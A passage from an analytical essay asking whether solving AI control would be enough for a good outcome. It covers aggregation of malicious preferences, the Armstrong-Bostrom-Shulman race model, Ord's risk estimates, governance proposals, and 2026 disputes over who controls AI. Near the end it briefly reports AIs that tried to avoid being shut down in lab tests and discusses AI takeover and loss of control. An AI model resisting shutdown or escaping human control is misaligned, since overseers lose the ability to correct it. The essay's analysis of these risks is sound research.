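where w_A is her own well-being, w_B is Bob's, and C_AB is how much she cares about his. If C_AB is positive, she is glad when he does well. If it is zero, she is indifferent to him, and if it is negative, she is pleased when he suffers. Bob's utility has the same form, with his own measure of how much he cares about her.

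In this example with invented numbers, option X gives Alice and Bob a well-being of 10 each. In option Y, Alice accepts 9 so that Bob gets 0. Bob is indifferent to Alice's well-being, so his utility equals his own well-being. A loyal machine maximizes Alice's utility, while an adding machine maximizes the sum of hers and Bob's. A third machine also adds, but first sets any negative value of C_AB to zero.

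| Alice's attitude to Bob | Loyal machine | Adding machine | Adding machine that disregards malice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C_AB = −0.5 | Y (9 against 5) | X (15 against 9) | X (20 against 9) |
| C_AB = −2 | Y (9 against −10) | Y (9 against 0) | X (20 against 9) |

The loyal machine chooses Y once C_AB falls below −0.1, so even a slight dislike is enough. The adding machine, which counts Alice and Bob equally, chooses Y only once C_AB falls below −1.1, because Alice's pleasure in Bob's misery then outweighs the misery.

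Having more victims wouldn't protect them. If Alice feels the same way about a million Bobs, the adding machine maximizes her well-being plus (1 + C_AB) times the total well-being of all the Bobs. When C_AB is below −1, this factor is negative, so making any Bob happier lowers the sum. An impartial machine would normally frustrate a tyrant by weighing his victims' interests against his, but a tyrant who hated each of them enough could still get his way. Mild prejudice can have the same effect if it is widespread. Suppose a thousand people each have a coefficient of only −0.01 towards one unpopular man. Together they add −10 times his well-being to the sum and he adds it once himself, for a net of −9 times, so the machine can raise the sum by making him miserable.

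Russell therefore takes up the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, as the third machine in the table does. Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. Leaving these preferences out solves the problem of Alice and Bob, and that of the thousand prejudiced neighbours. It is also a moral judgement that the builders make for everyone, including people who enjoy cruelty and would not share it. Yet Russell says elsewhere in the book that he doesn't want to put anyone's values into the machine.

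Coherent extrapolated volition would drop Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred would reject it on reflection, whereas Harsanyi's rule would drop it whatever Fred thought. Someone who remained malicious after any amount of reflection would keep his vote under Yudkowsky's proposal, and his malice might give him bargaining power. A note on the Arbital page credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this in one version, where people's extrapolated volitions negotiate and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the majority's expected value from failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The malicious 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm.

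Harsanyi's rule also has limits. Most wrongs that rulers commit serve their own comfort or security, and a ruler who starves a province to pay for palaces need not wish its people any harm. A machine that adds up everyone's gains and losses would usually stop him, because the people lose more than he gains. But it would favour what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone who gets so much more out of everything than other people that the total is highest when he has it all. Russell lists utility monsters among the difficulties in his slides for a talk, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online. Envy and pride are also a problem. Russell points out that someone who wants to be better off than her neighbour gains from his losses just as a malicious person does, and a machine that disregarded all such feelings would ignore a large part of what people care about.

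A sincere belief can also require harm without malice. In an exchange that Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that a machine that adds up everyone's utilities would respect different cultures, because an action affecting only Chinese people would reflect their values, and one affecting only Americans would reflect theirs. He adds that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life always outweighs his belief. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't follow from adding up utilities, because enough fervent believers could outweigh one victim, just as the prejudiced neighbours did.

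Adding up people's utilities also leaves open how much weight each person should get. The Future of Life Institute slides cite Harsanyi for the result that, if people share the same expectations about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights need not be equal. Apart from ties, a machine that gives Harriet a weight of one and everyone else zero also chooses a policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. The mathematics therefore can't settle whose interests should count, so whoever sets the weights must decide.

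### Who would choose such a machine

A controller with bad values would have little reason to install either design. Yudkowsky's procedure would reduce the controller's influence to that of one person among billions, and Harsanyi's rule would disregard the preferences the controller most wanted to satisfy. A merely self-interested controller might also refuse. If Russell is right that no ordinary customer would buy a wholly altruistic robot, a government is unlikely to order a wholly altruistic army. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits.

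Yudkowsky has an argument for one kind of bad controller. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and the programmers should follow it themselves because they know that they too may be mistaken. This conclusion depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that the programmers have "moral caution" as well as skill. His argument may persuade a fanatic who has doubts, but not a man who simply wants the world for himself, because he doesn't care whether a wiser humanity would agree.

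A result that Russell proved with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai has a similar scope. According to the Future of Life Institute slides, if people disagree about what will happen, a machine acting for all of them should give more weight to those whose predictions turn out to be correct. Each side, like the Taliban member and the humanist, can welcome this in advance because it expects to be right. A would-be tyrant might accept this arrangement if he were confident in his predictions, but he would do better with a machine that obeyed him whether he was right or wrong.

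Other people might stop the controller from choosing. Programmers could refuse to work on a loyal machine, and Yudkowsky insists that they may always switch the project off, though not steer it towards an outcome they prefer. But an owner with enough money could replace them. Governments could also require every machine on sale to give some weight to people other than its owner. That would constrain Harriet, and perhaps most companies, but a government could exempt its own machines, which are the ones a tyrant would use.

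A better reply is to make binding commitments before anyone knows who will win. According to Arbital, one of the main purposes of coherent extrapolated volition is to let people agree now on what others should do with an AI later. Nobody yet knows what the procedure would choose, so Alice has little ground for asking Carol to favor Alice's extrapolated wishes over Bob's, and including everyone is an obvious compromise. The people who agree could then set up checks to ensure the eventual builders follow the plan. Bostrom's common good principle would be a commitment of this general kind.

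Even selfish competitors might see a reason to share. Suppose ten of them have equal chances, and that the chance of anyone building a safe superintelligence is 60% if they race and 90% if they cooperate (again, the figures are invented). A competitor who races has a 6% chance of getting everything. One who agrees to an equal division among the ten has a 90% chance of getting a tenth. That is as good as a 9% chance of everything if he values influence in proportion to its size, and better if he dislikes gambling. But uncertainty about who will win gives him a reason to share only with the other nine, not with the rest of humanity. If all eight billion people got equal shares, his expected share would be about one nine-billionth of the total. Everyone else has to rely on being able to obstruct the project. Voters, employees, suppliers and rival governments have more power to do this early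 on, while the project still needs them.

The commitment also has to hold after someone wins a decisive strategic advantage. The winner could break any promise that depended on others to enforce it, so the checks would have to work beforehand, for instance by letting outside inspectors examine the machine's goal before anyone switched it on. Once a machine with the agreed goal was running and resisted tampering, the commitment would no longer need outside enforcement. The danger lies in the period before that, which may not be short. Arbital recommends against trying coherent extrapolated volition on the first advanced AI, because it is too difficult to get right, and suggests starting with a more limited machine that carries out particular tasks. The winner would then control an obedient and very powerful AI before he had to keep his promise, and he could use it against the people meant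 to hold him to it.

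## A race model, a reader survey and a risk estimate

Competitors who doubt that a winner would keep his promises have a reason to win themselves, even if that means neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race, which Bostrom summarises in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (Box 13). A survey linked to Tegmark's book and a table of risks in Ord's also give figures related to the question of who controls AI, but none of the three measures how often an obedient AI would lead to a bad outcome.

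### How the race works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c* (its skill at building AI), and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

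A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a rival has chosen a safety of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If the rival wins, the team can expect a value of 0.9 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the team's enmity. With an enmity of 0.2, this is 0.72, so the team would rather win only if its own safety is above 0.72. With an enmity of 0.9, the value falls to 0.09, so the team would rather win even if its own AI had a 90% chance of causing disaster. Distrust of rivals therefore raises the risk that the winning team fails to control its AI.

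Teams also give up more safety when skill matters less. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks, but if µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled and the least careful one wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

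In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The paper calls this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety. If one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

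*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

and the teams choose total safety if this comes to 1 or more. For example, with two teams and µ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 leads to a safety of 0.25, so three races in four end in disaster. If enmity is 0.25 or less, both teams take every precaution.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take risks because they would otherwise have little chance of winning. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety can be as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to 1, before the second team finds it worthwhile to compete by taking more risks. A lead of 0.1 thus allows a safety of 0.5 if enmity is 0.2, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1.

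The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams when µ = 0.5:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, by a great deal in some versions of the model but only a little when each team knows only its own capability. Even an enmity of 0.01 leaves a 67% risk then, because the weakest teams are reckless, slightly stronger teams would rather take some risk themselves than let a reckless team win, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn.

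Adding teams usually raises the risk. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 75% to 90%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is more likely to include a skilled team that can win without taking risks. Even then the reduction can be small. If µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

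### What the model leaves out

Enmity measures how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to have a controlled AI, not how bad that would be for the world. A company might have high enmity because it wants the profits for itself. A would-be tyrant would have high enmity towards a rival who planned to share the benefits with everyone. The model gives all teams the same enmity towards one another, so it can't distinguish a would-be tyrant from a team that rightly fears one.

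The model also counts every safe win as a success, whichever team wins. Suppose there are two teams, µ is 0.5, neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, and one of them would use a safe AI to rule the world as a tyranny. Each team has an even chance of winning. With an enmity of 1, there is a 75% chance of disaster, a 12.5% chance of tyranny and a 12.5% chance of a good outcome. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster drops to zero, and tyranny and a good outcome each have a 50% chance. Making the race safer is still worthwhile, since a good outcome is now four times as likely. But in both cases half of the safe wins lead to tyranny, and the model doesn't count these as failures because it measures failure only by the probability of disaster.

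This omission affects the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest, which include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", which is true in the model if "friendly" means safe. Merging two teams ends the race between them, which removes their reason to neglect safety but also leaves whoever runs the merged team without a competitor.

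The paper leaves aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Yet someone who expected a rival to set up a permanent and very cruel tyranny might feel this way. With an enmity of 1.5, losing to a rival with a safety of 0.9 has an expected value of −0.45, so the team would rather build an AI certain to cause a disaster.

In the model, the chance of solving control and the chance of a good outcome once it is solved can depend on each other. If teams expect a terrible outcome from a rival controlling the AI, they take more risks, which makes control less likely. So even people who care only about preventing loss of control have a reason to care who the controller would be and whether others trust them.

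The model is modest but useful evidence about Bostrom's own view. If everyone believed that solving control was enough for a good outcome, and cared only about the outcome, every team's enmity would be zero. Bostrom and his co-authors evidently thought that developers might see things differently, but they didn't say whether those developers would be right.

### What Tegmark asked his readers

Tegmark treated the question of who should be in control as one for the public. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied *Life 3.0*. The survey asked, "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" It also asked whether people wanted superintelligence, which it defined as "general intelligence far beyond human level", and whether an AI helper should be conscious. Other questions covered what a future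 civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the book's twelve scenarios people preferred. The results page gives the answers only in charts, and the percentages are hard to find in writing.

Exact percentages would still be weak evidence of whether people thought control was enough. Those who chose the enslaved-god scenario may have imagined decent controllers, while those who rejected it may have feared a tyrant, expected the machine to escape or felt sorry for it. People who wanted humans to be in control might also have changed their minds if they had been told which humans.

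The respondents chose to take part, so their preferences may differ from the public's. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to a self-selected sample. If half the public wanted humans in control, and that half was twice as likely to answer the survey, two-thirds of the answers would favour human control however many people responded. The results also aren't evidence of what Tegmark believes.

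The wording of the survey questions is slightly better evidence of his view. He introduces the question about wanting superintelligence with the worry that machines "would end up controlling us", and asks separately who should be in control. This matches how he treats the two problems in the book, although a survey question can't show how much weight he gave to either.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a national survey of 2,000 US adults. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. That majority treated control as necessary. The survey question didn't specify who would control the AI, and the reported findings don't show whether respondents also worried about who it would be.

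### What Ord's one in ten covers

Ord's numbers are in a table in chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, where he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from various causes over the next hundred years. As Fodor (2020) notes in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Ord puts the total at one in six, or about 17%, and attributes roughly ten percentage points of it to unaligned AI. No row is specifically for harm from AI that does what its controller wants. Such harm could come under at least three of Ord's rows:

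| Row in Ord's table | Estimate | Harm from obedient AI that it might include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Deliberate misuse, if Ord meant the label broadly |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Pathogens that people design with an AI's help |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | Lasting tyrannies that rely on AI |

The label "unaligned AI" suggests that the first row covers only AI with the wrong goals. In the pages reposted as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord says he has focused on an AI that seizes control because he finds this the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also names two other threats, a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI, and says experts disagree about which threat is the greatest. He doesn't say how much of the one in ten, if any, comes from these two threats, and the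 table has no separate figure for misuse.

Ord writes that after an AI takeover, humanity's future would depend on how the few people who built the system had set it up. With luck, he says, the result might be good or decent, but it could equally be a dystopia locked in forever. The builders' choices would still matter even though they had lost control of the machine. These cases would be hard to classify if we divided the one-in-ten risk into technical failures and bad human choices.

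Ord's estimate of one in fifty for other risks from human activity includes dystopias, along with nanotechnology, aliens, dangerous microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Even if all of that risk came from dystopias that depended on obedient AI, it would be only a fifth of his figure for unaligned AI. This gap is weak evidence that Ord thought bad controllers a much smaller danger, because he warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The true figures could then be about 1 in 17 for the other risks and 1 in 30 for unaligned AI, which would reverse the order.

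Even if a figure in the table is small, the risk once control is solved could be large. The sufficiency claim is about what happens if people have an obedient superintelligence, whereas Ord estimates the chance of catastrophe over a century in which they may never build one. Suppose the chance of a permanent tyranny that depends on obedient superintelligence is 2% over the century (another invented figure). If people have a 40% chance of building an obedient superintelligence in that time, the risk given that they build it is 5%, and if they have only a 10% chance, it is 20%. To draw any conclusion from his table, a reader would need to know how likely Ord thought people were to solve control.

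Ord's figures also assume that humanity will respond to the dangers, and he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if it did not. The one in ten is therefore the risk he expects to remain after serious work on alignment and other precautions. The table doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from better machines and how much from better institutions.

The survey evidence that Ord cites has the same limitation. In the Nautilus extract, he reports that half of the leading AI researchers surveyed in 2016 saw at least a 5% chance that the long-term impact of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Researchers could have given this answer because they feared a dictator with obedient machines or because they feared that the machines would take over. Ord uses the result to show that concern about AI was not a fringe position, and he doesn't need to separate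 the two fears to do that.

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He gave no new numbers because, he said, he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved very far. He saw large changes in AI but no clear direction in the overall risk. Language models had partly replaced the game-playing agents he had in mind when writing the book, and since they were not inherently agents, the scenario he had concentrated on no longer applied directly. They had also absorbed a lot of information about human values, so the difficulty was now to make them care about it. He thought governments' growing interest in AI was a good sign, but he worried that competition between the largest technology companies would lead to riskier releases, much as in the race model.

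In the same talk, Ord mentioned a danger from AI that does what a user asks, but under the topic of pandemics. Language models could help people with bad intentions learn how to engineer and release a dangerous pathogen. Very few people want to do this, he said, but as more people gain the ability, it becomes more likely that one of those few will have it. Developers could reduce the danger by removing such abilities from their systems, which would mean building AI that does less of what its users want.

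## What the authors recommended, in the books and afterwards

An author who recommends more than research on control may think that a good outcome requires more than control, but many political proposals would also help with control. In the race model, for example, merging two rival teams removes their reason to neglect safety. A recommendation is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim only if its author gives a reason for it that would still apply once every machine obeyed.

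### Bostrom's common good principle

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends that rival projects collaborate. Most of his reasons concern control: collaborators would hurry less, spend more on safety, share ideas about the control problem and avoid attacking one another. But he adds that collaboration would tend to spread the benefits of "a successfully controlled intelligence explosion" more fairly, a reason that applies only after control is solved.

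Bostrom concedes that a small project run by an altruist could share everything too. He expects broad collaborations to do better on average because every sponsor wants at least a fair share, more outsiders have a friend or relative in the project, and public oversight might prevent "a clique of programmers or private investors" from taking it all. A large group also has to give up less to share equally. If 90% of all people belong to the project, they can bring everyone else up to their level by giving up at most 10% of what they hold, whereas owners who made up 1% of humanity would have to give up 99%.

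Collaboration restrains a controller by adding other controllers who can object. Bostrom also suggests that partners could refuse to let their joint project form a singleton. This would help only while the partners stayed united, and his example of a hundred people, sixty of whom shut out the other forty, shows how they might split.

Bostrom thinks a formal worldwide agreement is unlikely until many more people take superintelligence seriously, and that working together too early might speed up AI. So for now he proposes a moral norm, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". Responsible people and organizations could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties, once someone had turned its vague wording into verifiable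 requirements.

The principle concerns the builders' aims, so a dictator would violate it even if his superintelligence obeyed him perfectly. But as long as the principle is voluntary, the main penalty for breaking it is a bad reputation, which would matter little to someone with a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's example of a more definite commitment is a "windfall clause", in which a firm promises that any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, will go to humanity as a whole. The promise costs almost nothing, because hardly any firm will reach the ceiling. A firm that made five trillion dollars would keep one trillion and distribute four, or about $500 for each of eight billion people. States could make a similar promise about any output above, say, 90% of the world's total.

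A windfall clause limits how much of the money the controller keeps, but not what the controller does with the AI. A ruler could use a superintelligence to crush his opponents without making a profit from it. Bostrom also says that the guarantee is valuable only to the extent that people can trust the commitments.

One of Bostrom's arguments for sharing is that it is fair to everyone whom the project endangers, which holds whether or not sharing makes control easier. Another appeals to self-interest, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He admits that this fails for people who care about rank, because they can't all be the richest, however many galaxies there are.

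His priorities in chapter 15 help explain why he wrote so much more about controlling AI than about the people who would control it. He looks for important, urgent problems where work is unlikely to make matters worse and where a little extra effort makes a large difference, a quality he calls "elastic". Encouraging kindness is important and urgent, he says, but probably not elastic, and he similarly doubts that a few more people could do much for world peace. He may therefore have written little about improving rulers because he thought it hard rather than unnecessary.

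His two general priorities are strategic analysis (looking for considerations that could overturn people's present plans) and building a community of capable people and donors. He wants early donors to be altruistic as well as astute, so that they can shape the field before "the usual venal interests" arrive. His more specific aims, which come next, include technical work on safety and persuading AI researchers to endorse the common good principle, though he warns that "pious words are not sufficient".

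### Principles, rules and a long reflection

In the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark prints the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others agreed on at a conference his institute held in California in January 2017. The last of the 23 principles is close to Bostrom's, but it adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which explicitly rules out a selfish controller. Another principle is that the power gained by controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. Separate principles cover safety and the alignment of AI with human values, so a company could satisfy those and still violate the two about power.

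Nobody can enforce the Asilomar principles. In chapter 5, Tegmark calls for lasting governance, which would more directly restrain the people who control AI, since a council with sound rules could stop one of its members from taking over. He describes how such a body might fail but doesn't design one.

Russell's main political recommendations, in the last chapter of *Human Compatible*, are rules about which AI designs developers may release and better policing of those who evade the rules. How much such rules would restrain a machine's owner depends on the design they require. Requiring every machine to weigh everyone's preferences would greatly hinder a tyrant who obeyed the law, but requiring every machine to let its owner switch it off would not. Russell wants enforcement mainly against villains who would lose control of their machines, so his call for it is weak evidence that he thought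 control was not enough. His call for a culture that values human ability, and the account of enfeeblement behind it, are better evidence.

In chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, Ord recommends that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then take the time to work out what kind of future would be best, a process he calls the long reflection, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Solving AI control would not complete the first step, because existential security also requires preventing permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Solving control also would not settle what people should want, a question Ord leaves to humanity as a whole.

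During the long reflection, nobody, including whoever controls the AI, is supposed to settle humanity's future. This safeguard works only if everyone waits. If ten governments had obedient superintelligences and nine waited, the tenth could use its own to impose the future it preferred.

Security therefore needs some means of enforcement, but Ord warns that a world government with a single point of control might increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, perhaps in a kind of constitution for humanity. He wants these rules for existential risks in general and doesn't say how they would apply to the owner of a superintelligence.

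### Bostrom's two problems

Bostrom distinguished controlling AI from governing its controllers more clearly in 2017 than he had in his book. In the slides for *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, his talk at the Asilomar conference that January, he lists "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" as separate tasks people can work on now to make a good outcome as likely as possible. Scalable control means methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable.

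The slides don't define the governance problem, but *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper he published the same year, defines two "paramount problems". The control problem is to build AI that acts as its designers mean it to. The political problem is to get the people and organisations who gain power from such AI to use it for everyone's benefit. These definitions are hard to reconcile with the claim that solving control is enough, because there would be no political problem left to solve if designers' intentions were always good or if control made them good.

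Both the talk and the paper are about openness, by which Bostrom mainly means publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly. In the talk he guesses that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of the next one if there is little openness, a few months ahead if there is a lot, and not ahead at all if openness is complete. A smaller lead makes it harder for one group to monopolize the benefits, but it also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a working AI needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a two-year lead can do the work and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a three-month lead will be overtaken halfway through unless its rival is equally careful.

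The paper covers several other effects, and openness often helps with one problem while making the other worse.

| Effect of openness | On the control problem | On the political problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closer race | The leader can't easily pause, or accept a slower but safer AI | A small group is less likely to capture the future, but the world is less likely to coordinate |
| More outside involvement | Independent experts can find dangers that insiders overlook | Governments and the public can see what is coming and intervene |
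| A lasting habit of sharing | Developers who expect a share have less reason to rush | The winner may find it harder to keep everything |

Openness could make a small group that answers to nobody more likely to win, but even this effect is uncertain. Bostrom expects large groups to have more than a proportional advantage if every developer has to make all the discoveries itself. If everyone shares ideas and the winner only adds the last one, a group's chances may be proportional to its size. Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred other groups have ten each. If chances are proportional to size, the small groups together have a 50% chance of winning. If chances are proportional to the square of size (a rule invented for this example), they have only about a 1% chance.

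Bostrom calls a lower risk of monopoly "attractive". But he adds that a lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic", because a divided world may be unable to stop somebody from using a devastating weapon. In the talk he calls the worry behind this the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that at some level of technology, any small and reasonably competent group could destroy the world. He tentatively judges that the political effects of a closer race are, on the whole, harmful from the standpoint of existential risk. So he regarded capture by a small group as a real danger, but not one to avoid regardless of the other risks.

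In the talk, Bostrom recommends "openness for now". Later, trusted leading groups should coordinate or pool their research, be able to withhold dangerous findings until sharing them is safe, and credibly commit to sharing "benefits and influence". This goes further than the windfall clause, which shares only money. But in the paper he notes that any such plan has a problem, because a developer that can stop being open whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share later. He suggests other ways of building trust, such as owning shares in one another's companies, setting up joint research ventures, and being open about goals and governance so that outsiders can supervise a project's plans without seeing its code.

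None of this is a change of view. In chapter 11 of his book, Bostrom had already said that if one project wins, the outcome depends on that project's goals as well as on control. In 2017 he named this second factor and listed it alongside control.

### What Russell, Ord and Tegmark said later

Russell's 2022 essay *If We Succeed* repeats the structure of his book's last chapter. Russell describes the technical obstacles to beneficial AI, then supposes that people overcome all of them and asks whether humanity is then "home free". The obstacles include deciding what a machine should do about "the preferences of evil individuals", so he is supposing that people have solved much more than how to make machines obey. He answers "Not necessarily". People would still have to agree to adopt the safe design and keep others from using a different one.

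He is fairly hopeful about agreement, because an early failure would hurt the whole industry, giving companies a reason to support strict standards. He is "less sanguine" about enforcement, again because of malware. In the book, people overrule machines that try to preserve human independence, but in the essay, people may design machines to give that independence slightly less weight. The design would then be partly at fault, so the essay's account of enfeeblement is weaker evidence than the book's that well-designed machines would not be enough.

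Near the end of the essay, Russell writes that solving the control problem may be what Bostrom called "the essential task of our age". The phrase comes from the last paragraph of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom describes a broader priority of reducing existential risk and also putting civilization on a path to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". A reader who saw the phrase only in Russell's essay could easily think Bostrom put control above everything else.

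Ord also changed his emphasis more than his view. In his February 2024 talk, he paid new attention to language models and commercial competition, but he didn't withdraw his recommendation that humanity achieve security first and then reflect.

Tegmark has changed the most, though mainly in how he thinks people should restrain controllers. In February 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to let the Pentagon use its AI as it saw fit or risk losing its contract. Military officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, for broader authority over its products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused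 the Pentagon's demand.

The two sides disagreed about who may decide what an AI is for, which is a question about the controller. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing mass surveillance of US citizens and AI that kills without meaningful human control. But he said people's safety and basic rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to put these limits into law.

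His case is partly technical, since he calls current AI systems "inherently unpredictable" and unsuited to decisions with very high stakes. But he would object to fully autonomous weapons even "if they could be made effective", because he says they would threaten human dignity and liberty, might escalate conflicts by accident, and would spread to hostile states and armed groups. Solving the control problem would not fully answer this objection, because reliable weapons could be just as useful to an oppressive government or a terrorist.

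A law would restrain both the company and the government, and neither the company nor the military could cancel it alone. But it would depend on officials and soldiers respecting it, and AI could make their respect matter less, as in Tegmark's story of police who never refuse an order.

Later in 2026, Tegmark told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that the loss of control over AI has already happened, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's summary of the interview, *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* ("Artificial intelligence is already out of control"). He seems to mean that society has lost control over how companies develop AI, not that a machine has taken over. He says the heads of the leading companies don't trust one another, so none of them can leave the race even if they see the danger, and the rest of the world has to help them out of it. He also accuses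 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of breaking earlier promises.

In 2017 Tegmark published voluntary principles and asked readers which future they preferred. By 2026 he was calling for binding limits. He had changed his mind about whether voluntary promises work, but he has held throughout that an obedient AI could serve bad ends. He was already arguing against autonomous weapons in chapter 3 of the book.

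### The argument for putting control first

People who deny that control is enough can still believe that it should come first, because a controller's values affect the outcome only if there is a controller. Bostrom makes the basic point in a parenthesis in chapter 14, while discussing how much people will collaborate after superintelligence arrives. If they haven't solved the control problem by then, he says, how much they collaborate "may scarcely matter".

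By the earlier arithmetic, how much reformers could improve the odds of a good outcome depends on the chance of solving control. If they raised the chance that the controller is good from 50% to 90%, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 24 percentage points with a 60% chance of solving control, but by only two points with a 5% chance.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares present the extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the Persuasion interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares summarises their argument by saying that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, everybody on the planet will most likely die. On this argument, the outcome would probably be the same whether the builder's intentions were good or bad.

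Soares explains that developers grow modern AI instead of building it. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to a few lines of code and correct them. To make a modern AI, they run an automatic process that adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the machine can hold a conversation. They understand the process but not the result. When an AI threatens a reporter, as a Microsoft chatbot did a few years ago, nobody can find a faulty line and delete it. Soares also mentions AIs that tried to avoid being shut down, though he grants that the lab conditions were somewhat contrived.

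This argument leaves open whether control would be enough, because Soares and Yudkowsky claim only that control is necessary and that nobody has it. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried at length about programmers who might hijack humanity's future, but he has less reason to worry about that now that he expects every programmer to lose control. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute promotes a study with a similar thesis, Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, which it summarises as an argument that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If that is right, the winner of the race would not control them.

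Some people inside the industry also regard control as unsolved. In *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a late 2026 Common Dreams report, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warns that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence far more capable than people. He asks the industry to prioritize safety and alignment and to leave its "default path". He would have an obvious interest in announcing a solution if Meta had one, though his warning is not a technical result and he doesn't claim that control is impossible.

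The case for putting control first is stronger for superintelligence than for the systems that come before it. Davidson and colleagues, for example, describe coups that use AI far less capable than the machines Soares has in mind. In such a coup, the values of whoever controlled the AI would matter before anyone had solved, or failed to solve, the hardest version of the control problem.

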